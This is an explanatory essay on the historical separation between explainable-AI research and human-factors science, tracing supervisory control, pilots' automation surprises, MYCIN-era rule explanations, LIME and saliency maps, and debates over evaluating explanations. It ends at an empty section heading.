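# Why explainable AI research developed largely apart from human-factors science

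## What human factors and explainable AI each study

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making an AI system's outputs and behavior understandable to people. Human factors is the science of how people perform with machines and how to design machines and work to suit them. Human-factors researchers had studied pilots, plant operators and other overseers of automatic equipment for decades before large numbers of machine-learning researchers took up explanation. That shift sped up with a program that DARPA, the US defense research agency, drew up in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. Both groups were interested in how people make sense of machines, but XAI researchers used little of what human-factors researchers had learned.

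A hypothetical case shows what the two fields had in common. An operator supervises five drones that are searching a flooded valley for survivors. The drones fly themselves. She assigns each one an area, watches a map and some video, and steps in when something goes wrong. Drone 3 then leaves its search pattern and turns east. Its software may have detected a person on a roof, it may be heading to a landing site because its battery is low, or a sensor may have failed. Each of these calls for a different response, and she still has to watch the other four drones.

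### The operator's problem in human-factors terms

The operator's job is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. In an early study of such work, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, especially those that could do part of the job alone. Divers of the period were already working near the greatest depths they could survive, and no robot could handle a task that differed every time. Engineers therefore had a computer run short, well-defined parts of the work while a person planned, watched, and either reprogrammed the machine or took the controls. The drone operator works the same way but supervises five machines instead of one.

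When drone 3 turns, the operator lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley defines this as having three levels. A person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean, and projects what they will do in the near future. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) adopts this definition for its work on XAI. At the first level, the operator sees that drone 3 has turned and that its battery is at 30 percent. At the second, she understands that it is leaving to land. At the third, she foresees that the north end of the valley will go unsearched unless she moves another drone there. An alarm that flashes whenever a drone leaves its pattern would help her with the first level but do almost nothing for the other two.

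A drone operator needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails, to get from perceiving what is happening to projecting what will happen next. Suppose she believes the drones turn back at 20 percent battery, but the software also allows for wind and distance. She will then mistake a sensible return at 30 percent for a fault, and may override it.

Observability is how well a person can tell, while the work is going on, what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Unlike situation awareness, which is a state of the operator, observability depends on how well the machine and its displays suit her task. A complete log of drone 3's computations adds nothing to observability if she can open it only after the flight, or if reading it takes ten minutes she does not have.

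Often the operator will not find out why the drone turned, and will have to decide whether she trusts it enough to let it carry on. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust influences such decisions because complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. They distinguish misuse, when people rely on automation in conditions that violate its assumptions, from disuse, when people reject capabilities it really has. Letting the drone land when its battery sensor has failed would be misuse. XAI researchers usually speak of over-reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. It would be disuse if the operator had seen three false alarms that morning and overrode a drone that had found a survivor.

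The goal is therefore calibrated trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), drawing on Muir (1987), describes this as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance. For the operator, that means trust that matches how reliable the drone is in the case at hand. Knowing that the drones are right 95 percent of the time does not tell her whether this turn is one of the other 5 percent. A display that makes people trust the drones more, whether the drones are right or wrong, has not necessarily improved anything. Much of the later argument about explanations depends on this point.

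### What pilots did not know about their autopilots

The best-documented evidence that skilled people lose track of automation comes from airliners. In the 1980s manufacturers began selling aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which screens replaced many of the dials and a computer called the Flight Management System could follow a programmed route from takeoff through landing. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) described a three-year study of crews flying one such aircraft, the Boeing 757, at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic, with mixed feelings about workload and errors. But roughly 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. Wiener reported that the three most common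 questions in these cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, investigated the reasons for such answers. Cognitive engineering is the branch of human factors that designs technology around the thinking a job requires. They found that the trouble centered on modes, the settings that determine how an automatic system will respond. The Flight Management System on the Boeing 737-300 offered at least five ways to change altitude. It could also switch modes without an immediate command from the pilot, for instance on reaching a target altitude or to prevent an unsafe speed.

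Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Among those with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them. The incidents that the pilots described were more useful. In one, air traffic controllers had leveled the aircraft off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out what had happened. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews in training for the same aircraft. The crews learned the routine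 procedures quickly, but in their last sessions they were still confused about how the parts of the system interacted.

For the third study they put 20 airline pilots in a training simulator, one at a time, for a 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft, with an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods had built the flight around the problems that the first two studies had turned up, and an observer put questions to the pilots during quiet moments. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Less familiar situations went much worse:

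- Just before takeoff the observer asked how the pilot would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left this step out. Of the four who included it, one thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.
- Five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that they should expect to see during the takeoff roll.
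- On the final approach the simulator cut the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching indicator vanished from the display in front of the pilots. Some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

These results have limits. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to return the questionnaire. The simulator pilots were volunteers, and they were asked about abandoning a takeoff but didn't have to carry one out. Two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. No one flew with a better display for comparison. Sarter and Woods blame both weak feedback from the displays and faulty mental models, but their design cannot show how much each contributed. They think the two reinforce each other, since a pilot who cannot see what the system is doing cannot correct a wrong idea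 of how it works.

The studies do establish that professionals could run a system every day, mostly without trouble, and misunderstand it without knowing. One pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." This is a problem for anyone who measures understanding by asking people whether they understand. Such misunderstandings can also be fatal, as in the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore that Sarter and Woods describe. The pilot selected a lower altitude when doing so also put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

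### Norman on silent machines

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the fault in cockpits was poor feedback rather than too much automation. One of his cases was a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

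Norman also described an accident that involved no automation, to show that automation was not the essential factor. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain had become incapacitated, and may already have died. The first officer did not realize, because this captain hardly ever answered his colleagues' calls and often flew low. Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which a captain hands the controls of an aircraft with a developing fault to an autopilot in one version and to a first officer in another. From the captain's perspective, both are a kind of automation. But the first officer would probably remark that he seemed to be correcting more and more, and wonder why, and the crew would start looking for the cause.

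A machine can be unobservable even when its data are in plain view. This kind of autopilot moves the same controls the pilots use, so the crews could have seen the control wheel slowly turning. In another of Norman's cases, a fuel leak, the captain noticed the turned wheel only after the flight engineer commented on an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-creation of that incident in a NASA simulator, the crew member playing the engineer also missed the wheel, even though he had read the accident report.

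Norman also argued that designers kept leaving feedback out because the automation itself does not need it. A designer building a device to keep an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level, so feedback seems secondary until the device fails.

Norman's evidence was thin, consisting of three incidents and an experiment he had yet to run, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how to provide the feedback he wanted. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual rudder corrections, but the next fault would involve some other system. Catching faults in general would take a machine that could reason about its own condition and report it without becoming a nuisance. He thought this would require more intelligent machines, so his 1989 human-factors paper was in effect a request for help from AI researchers.

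### What explainable AI sets out to do

Under one widely used definition of XAI, which Sanneman and colleagues quote, an explainable system can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. The first ability answers Wiener's question "Why did it do that?" and the third answers "What will it do next?" People need the second to calibrate their trust in the system. Wiener's other question, "What is it doing?", has no counterpart in the definition, perhaps because XAI researchers have more often had in mind a system that produces a decision than one that is flying an aircraft. The aims are otherwise nearly the same, so differences in stated goals cannot fully explain why the two fields developed separately.

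*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the DARPA program, starts from a different immediate problem, though. Decision makers have to justify a computer's conclusion to executives, shareholders or regulators, which they can do with a simple model such as logistic regression but not with a deep neural network.

Logistic regression is a standard example of an inherently interpretable model, one whose workings a person can follow directly. Imagine that drone 3 uses one to estimate the probability $p$ that it ought to land, from its battery level $x_1$, the headwind $x_2$ and the distance to the landing site $x_3$:

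$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)}}$$

Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The sign of each weight shows whether more of that input makes landing more or less likely, and its size shows how strongly the input counts, given the units. An engineer who wants to know why the drone turned can multiply three pairs of numbers and see which product affected the decision most. This gets harder as the number of inputs grows, so interpretability is a matter of degree. An engineer could still inspect a model with 400 weights, but it would be difficult in practice.

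The part of the software that looks for people in video is probably a deep network with millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. For such models, researchers mostly use post-hoc explanation, which explains an output after the model has produced it, usually with a separate method. A feature-importance method ranks the inputs by how much they contributed to a prediction. A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how much a small change to it would alter the result. Other methods summarize in words how an agent tends to act. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can be clear and plausible but wrong about what the model computed.

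Whether a model is interpretable is a separate question from whether a machine is observable. If a drone's landing formula is in a manual but the headwind reading is three menus down, the drone is unobservable to its operator even though its model is interpretable. A saliency map with a bright patch over a rooftop might let her see at once why the drone turned, but it would not show where the drone will be in five minutes. Human-factors researchers have built displays for that purpose, called agent transparency displays, which show an automated agent's goals, reasoning and expected results.

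### What "apart" could mean

Complaints that technologists ignore human factors are older than XAI, and wider. In an essay that opens the 1993 report by Sarter and Woods, David Woods objected that researchers framed their work on intelligent systems in terms of the technologies they built them from. The question of what would actually help a user then fell to whoever had picked the computing method, or to the expert who supplied the knowledge. Norman later said much the same of automated cars, whose developers seemed to him to be repeating errors that aviation had already paid for. Such complaints are easy to make and hard to test, because "ignoring" can mean several things. For XAI, five of them can be checked:

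- Whom researchers cite. This is the easiest to count and the easiest to satisfy, since one sentence in an introduction will do it.
- Which theories they use. An XAI paper can mention situation awareness and then design its explanation without asking which of the three levels the user needs help with.
- What they measure. Human-factors researchers have tested instruments for this. One, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, puts questions to people at several points during a task about what is happening and what will happen next. Another, the NASA Task Load Index, asks them afterwards how demanding the task was. XAI researchers have more often asked users to rate an explanation or to guess a system's next decision, and Sanneman and colleagues note that nobody has validated most such measures in experiments with people.
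- Whom they test, if they run a user study at all, meaning a study of how people understand, judge or perform with a system. Woods wanted participants who do the job in question, or people with long practice at something close to it. Sarter and Woods used airline pilots, and students would have taught them little about what experienced pilots get wrong.
- Who sits on the team. A project with a human-factors specialist among its designers differs from one that calls the specialist in to evaluate a finished tool.

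A project can pass one of these checks and fail another. DARPA had psychologists and human-factors researchers working inside its program, so the fields were in contact, which satisfies the last check. Yet in their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues still saw a need to recommend that XAI researchers describe their participants, procedures and control conditions as experimental psychologists do, which suggests that many were not doing so. By 2023, Sanneman and colleagues could cite a group of XAI experiments that used established human-factors measures of workload and trust. The workload results were mixed, as explanations reduced workload in some experiments, increased it in others, and had little effect in the rest.

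The human side of XAI also spans several literatures. Human-computer interaction studies how people use computers and how to design interfaces for them. It shares methods and some researchers, including Norman, with human factors, but much of it concerns software that waits for user input, whereas human factors grew up around aircraft and industrial plants that keep running whether or not anyone acts. Psychologists of explanation study what people look for in an explanation and when one satisfies them. They have found, for instance, that a learner's goals affect what counts as a good explanation. In the case of drone 3, a human-factors researcher would want to know whether the operator noticed the turn in time and responded correctly. A human-computer interaction researcher might start with how she asks the system for a reason and what the screen shows in response. A psychologist of explanation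 would want to know which reason satisfies her and why.

An XAI paper that draws on one of these literatures may not draw on the others. Counting citations to the psychology of explanation as contact with human factors makes the fields look closer than they were, while searching only human-factors journals may miss real research on users. The boundaries are blurred enough to confuse even specialists. Mueller and colleagues, for example, give the psychology of explanation and human factors separate headings, but list under human factors a 2018 paper by Abdul and colleagues subtitled "An HCI Research Agenda".

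## Explanation in AI, from reasoning traces to model approximations

About four decades before DARPA's program, AI researchers were already working on explanation. In the 1970s and 1980s, an explanation was usually a reasoning trace, a record of the program's steps translated into English. Since the mid-2010s, it has often been an approximation, a small model that imitates a large one closely enough to show which inputs mattered.

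### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a treatment. It was an expert system, a program that drew conclusions from if-then rules its builders had collected from specialists. One rule was that if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The rating, called a certainty factor, measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

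MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about its identity and then tried to establish their conditions, which often meant applying further rules. It could establish some conditions only by asking the physician, who could type WHY instead of answering.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces one such exchange. It begins with a question from MYCIN about whether the patient caught the infection in a hospital. In response to WHY, the program printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established, including that the organism was Gram-negative and rod-shaped, and then displayed rule 37, under which an infection caught outside a hospital would be strong evidence for the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. A second WHY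 displayed the next goal, which was to use rule 3 to determine the organism's identity from its category. The physician could also enter HOW to see how the program had established any item on its list. It cited rule 27 for one item and, for the Gram stain, the physician's own answer to question 11.

MYCIN drew its answers from a record called the history tree. Each node stored a goal, the questions and rules MYCIN had tried in pursuing it, and why any rule had failed. MYCIN moved up the tree to answer WHY and down to answer HOW. Translating the rules into English was fairly easy because the builders had composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blank sentence template.

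Unlike most later explanations, MYCIN's could not be wrong about which rules the program had used, because they came from its own record. This did not guarantee that a physician could do much with the rules.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to train medical students. He expected MYCIN's explanations to work for teaching too, but they were of little use to students. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he had been bothered since 1975 by a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, because he couldn't see the reason for it.

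The reason for the rule is that the drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. Clancey calls this kind of causal knowledge *support* in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. MYCIN contained none of it for this rule and didn't need it to give correct advice. A physician might need it, because the rule alone gives no basis for deciding whether to accept discolored teeth when no other drug will work.

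The rules also left out *strategy*, the plan that determines which possibilities to consider first. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended only on when someone had entered them. If a physician wondered why it brought up alcoholism before steroids, the true reason could be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. Elsewhere the order was deliberate, but the rules did not record its purpose. Whoever wrote rule 543 had put "the infection is meningitis" ahead of "the infection is bacterial", and MYCIN could not explain that choice. Strategy in turn depends on *structure*, the classifications that let a physician think in terms of, say, common and unusual causes of meningitis. MYCIN's knowledge base did not state, for example, that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

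When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. They no longer went through the intermediate steps because these hardly ever changed from one patient to the next. Clancey therefore did not think that the specialists had left out steps of their own reasoning that the builders should have put back. A justification differs from a record of how anyone reached a decision, and a student may need a justification where an expert does not. By 1993 Clancey was describing rule explanations as "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule without proving it correct.

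William Swartout, then at MIT, found a similar gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes their questions. Some were about how the program calculated a figure, which it could explain by translating its own code. One user didn't know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was poor but steady. Another asked why the program recommended a temporary cut in the dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The programmers had known this, but they had not put it in the code because the program could recommend the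 cut without it.

Translated code also included details that no physician would want to read. In one case, the program had lowered a dose because of a thyroid condition. Its explanation described at length the items it had added to and removed from internal lists, and included setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but never plainly stated that the patient would get less of the drug.

Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was to have another program write the advisor and record its reasons. He supplied facts about the heart and the drug, such as that a high calcium level makes parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. He also supplied principles of treatment, such as that a physician should check for conditions that add to a drug's dangers and lower the dose if any are present. The automatic programmer started from an abstract goal and broke it into smaller ones until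 it reached working code, storing each step. When a user asked for a justification, XPLAIN could trace the current line of code back to the facts and principles behind it. *XPLAIN* (1983) reports that Swartout had rebuilt major portions of the advisor this way, with explanations he judged superior.

This works only if someone can write down the medical knowledge before the program is built. A neural network gets its weights from examples, and training doesn't produce a list of reasons that people can consult.

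### What the user was doing meanwhile

Better explanations alone would not have gotten MYCIN into hospitals. Physicians in one survey did rank the ability to explain decisions first among 15 features of a diagnostic program, and ranked never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth. But Mueller and colleagues also list practical obstacles: in the late 1970s, MYCIN had no patient databases to draw on, the wards had no computer terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

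Human-factors researchers objected to how such systems divided work between the user and the machine. David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research center in Pittsburgh, described a typical consultation in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). The user types in the data the machine requests, then accepts or overrides its solution, which may come with an explanation. In effect, the user gathers data for the machine and filters out its mistakes. The user is responsible for the outcome but has little control over how the machine reaches its solution. Woods thought people in this position risked either rejecting everything the machine produced or giving up their own judgment.

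He also asked how well people could tell a machine's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, and found that very little was known. He suggested treating this as a signal detection problem, which describes a person's performance by sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person separates good advice from bad, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting any. An explanation that affects only the criterion can persuade people to accept more advice, both good and bad. Developers who wanted physicians to adopt their systems could easily have mistaken this greater acceptance for success.

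Woods proposed instead designing the person and the machine as a single "joint cognitive system" and judging how well they performed together. He drew on studies of people who went to a university computing service for help. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts and gave a solution, often to a slightly different problem. In the better ones, both parties worked out what the problem was. By this standard, an explanation of how the machine reached its answer is only a small part of good advice. A user also wants to know what would happen if she did something else, and what side effects to expect.

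Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, examined these concerns by observing technicians of varying experience as they used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system's designers had assumed that a technician would carry out the requested checks and enter the results. But the technicians met faults outside the system's competence, instructions that were not specific enough, and earlier mistakes that they had to notice and undo. To overcome these problems, they had to understand the equipment and participate actively, and those who just followed the system's instructions did worse. Although the study covered only one expert system, it is strong evidence against designing for a passive user, because the failures arose from ordinary features of repair work.

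It also shows that the fields were once in contact. Human-factors researchers were studying a current AI product with its intended users, and Woods had made his case in *AI Magazine*, which AI researchers read.

### The explainability winter

The contact did not last, partly because research on explanation declined as expert systems lost favor. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter." Their evidence is a histogram of the relevant publications they found for each year, so it depends on what they searched for and counted as relevant. They also list work that continued throughout, including explanations for probabilistic models, software agents, and programs that reason from past cases.

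Some of the more successful descendants of expert systems were tutoring programs. SHERLOCK taught Air Force technicians to troubleshoot electronic circuits. In a 1995 evaluation that Mueller and colleagues cite, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed technicians with ten or more years after about 25 hours of training on SHERLOCK. The evaluator credited realistic scenarios and learning by doing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of explanation, but it does suggest that some of what people need to know about a complicated system is easier to teach before the job than during it.

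Mueller and colleagues remark that there was "nothing like a winter" in cognitive systems engineering (also called cognitive engineering). They offer little support beyond a 1995 paper by de Greef and Neerincx, who modeled how experts reason when using a statistics program and designed an interface around the model. In an experiment, users with little expertise performed better with that interface. The example fits the remark, but one paper can't show how active a whole field was. If the remark is right, human-factors researchers spent these years learning how to support people's reasoning while few AI researchers were working on explanation.

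When AI researchers returned to explanation in the 2010s, the programs they had to explain had changed. Mueller and colleagues warned that researchers would probably have to relearn the lessons of the 1980s, and that even the explanations that seemed inadequate then would now be hard to produce. MYCIN's rules were written in terms that physicians used, but a deep network's trace is a very long series of multiplications, and translating it into English would not help anyone.

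### How LIME approximates a model

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, avoids the trace altogether. It treats the model as a black box, changes the input in many small ways, and watches what happens to the output. It then fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a prediction as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

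The symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining, such as one image.
- $f$ is the original model, and $f(x)$ is the probability it gives for some class, such as "person".
- $g$ is a candidate explanation. It is itself a small model, from a family $G$ of models that people can read, such as linear models or short decision trees.
- $\pi_x$ is a measure of closeness to $x$. Altered inputs that are more like the original get more weight.
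- $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighborhood of $x$.
- $\Omega(g)$ is the complexity of the explanation, for example the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model.
- $\arg\min$ picks the $g$ that makes the sum in brackets smallest, and $\xi(x)$ is the result.

For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and grays out random selections of them. A list of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which patches are still visible, and $z$ is the altered picture itself. The loss is then a weighted sum of squared errors:

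$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the altered picture and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues use $\Omega$ as a cap that rules out explanations with more than $K$ nonzero weights and adds no penalty to the rest.

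Suppose drone 3 from the earlier search-and-rescue example sends back a picture with a detector score of 0.90, the estimated probability that it contains a person. To keep the arithmetic short, let the picture have two patches, an orange shape (A) and the shadow beside it (B). Let each grayed-out patch halve the weight, so that $D^2$ is the number of grayed-out patches and $\sigma^2 \approx 1.44$. The explanation has the form $g = w_A z'_A + w_B z'_B$.

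| Visible patches | Detector's output $f(z)$ | Weight $\pi_x(z)$ | Best linear fit $g(z')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.92 |
| A only | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations, $3w_A + 2w_B = 2.6$ and $2w_A + 3w_B = 2.0$, so $w_A = 0.76$ and $w_B = 0.16$. The operator would see that the orange shape accounts for most of the detection. The remaining loss is 0.002, so the imitation is close. If $K$ were 1, LIME would keep only the orange shape, with a weight of 0.87, and the loss would rise to 0.023.

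Now suppose the detector responds only to the two patches together, outputting 0.90 for both but 0.10 for either one alone. The best fit gives each patch a weight of 0.38, and the loss is 0.098, about fifty times its earlier value. The operator would see two equal bars and might wrongly conclude that either patch was fair evidence of a person on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation can fail when the model is strongly nonlinear even close to $x$. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the model and showing that estimate to the user.

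The explanation also depends on which altered inputs LIME draws. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that a user should not overlook. In 2016, LIME also took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network, which is fine for an engineer checking a model but too slow for someone supervising five drones.

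### How Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME

Many of the experiments in the LIME paper had no human participants. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten words to classify any review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. In others, they labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and had a "simulated user" reject any prediction that would change if the untrustworthy words in its explanation were removed. LIME did better than the alternatives on this test. The result shows that the explanations carried the right information, but not how well people would use them, since people can misread a chart or get tired.

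They also ran three experiments with people. The first used two programs that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was 94.0 percent accurate on the standard test but only 57.3 percent accurate on a new set of web pages, because it relied on accidents of the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The other had learned from cleaned data and scored 88.6 percent on the standard test and 69.0 percent on the web pages. Workers recruited online, 100 for each version of the experiment, looked at explanations from both programs and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. They generally chose the better program, even though it had scored lower on the standard test. They did best with LIME's explanations and a varied set of examples chosen by an algorithm. But a simpler explanation method also worked well, and every group saw explanations, so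 it is hard to tell how much LIME contributed.

In the second experiment, workers deleted words they considered irrelevant from the worse program's explanations. Each chain of edits passed from one worker to the next over three rounds and took about 11 minutes in total. The retrained programs then did much better on the new pages.

The third is the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

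The drop in trust was justified, since the classifier was bad. But there was no good classifier for comparison, so the result could reflect either better-calibrated trust or greater suspicion in general. There was also no group that simply looked at the same pictures twice. In all three experiments, people inspected or repaired a model before anyone relied on it, as developers need to do. None of the experiments tested the situation of an operator, who has to decide about one case under time pressure, with other things to watch.

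The paper does cite one human-factors study, by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), as evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept automated systems. The study also found that participants who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted.

### Saliency maps

A common alternative to LIME for image networks is the saliency map. The basic version takes the network's score for a class, $S_c$, and calculates the size of its derivative with respect to each pixel, $|\partial S_c / \partial x_i|$, without needing altered copies of the image. Pixels with larger derivatives appear brighter in the map.

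Such maps are quick to compute and easy to look at, but they can mislead people who judge them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random ones. Some methods still produced much the same map, because they were mainly picking out edges in the picture. Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence is, so two people could see the same bright patch over a roof and disagree about whether the network had responded to a person or to the chimney.

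### Evaluation without people

Researchers had no agreed way to decide which explanation was better. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations into three kinds:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on a real task, or a simplified part of it. Doctors might make diagnoses with the system's help, and the researcher would check whether they caught more errors.
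- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that ordinary people can do. Participants might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures some formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few weights it has.

Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that evaluating explanations without people is appealing, because even simple experiments with human participants take time, money and ethical approval, which may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. Once a researcher has chosen a formal measure, the remaining task is optimization, which machine-learning researchers are very good at. They can publish a comparison showing that a new method produces shorter explanations than an old one at the same accuracy, without ever testing whether anyone understands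 them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim, by contrast, thought functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once someone had validated the measure, for example in experiments with people. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical, and those exceptions cover a lot of new research. The number of weights in an explanation is a reasonable measure if people understand shorter explanations better for the task at hand, but researchers have to check that they do. Few had checked, judging by *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), which noted that studies with human subjects were still rare. LIME has a similar gap. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for human limits by capping the length of an explanation, but they fixed the cap at a constant and left other values to future work.

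The taxonomy is compatible with human factors, and application-grounded evaluation is close to what Woods wanted in 1985. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested that the right explanation depends on the user's expertise and available time, and gave operating a plant as an example of a task that leaves little time. For examples of good practice, however, they pointed to human-computer interaction and data visualization.

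Aviation research might have improved one of the examples in "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning". The paper lists aircraft collision avoidance among systems that need no explanation, on the grounds that it works without human intervention and people have good reason to trust it. But on most airliners the system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while their collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. The controller could not see the system's instruction. An explanation of the algorithm would probably not have helped, but the collision shows that even a well-tested system can depend on what people know about it.

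### The trade-off between accuracy and explainability

Post-hoc methods are attractive partly because many researchers assume that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. If so, a developer who insists on a readable model has to accept more errors, so it is better to train the accurate model and explain it afterwards. In a version of this argument, Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that readable models suit some domains but thought that in others, such as text, they are less flexible, accurate or efficient. A model with five to ten weights can use only a few words from a vocabulary of thousands.

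In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data are carefully prepared and the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age or the number of past arrests. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of prior offenses was about as accurate.

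Rudin also objected to post-hoc explanations as such. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong some of the time. If it matches the model's output 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user usually doesn't know which cases those are.

Her argument is strongest for tables of data and weaker for images and language, where complex networks have a clearer advantage. She pointed to networks designed to be interpretable, such as one that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with examples it has learned, but these still have to compete with less restricted networks. Human-factors questions also remain even when a model is readable. MYCIN's rules were readable, but they left out much of what physicians and students wanted to know.

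### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

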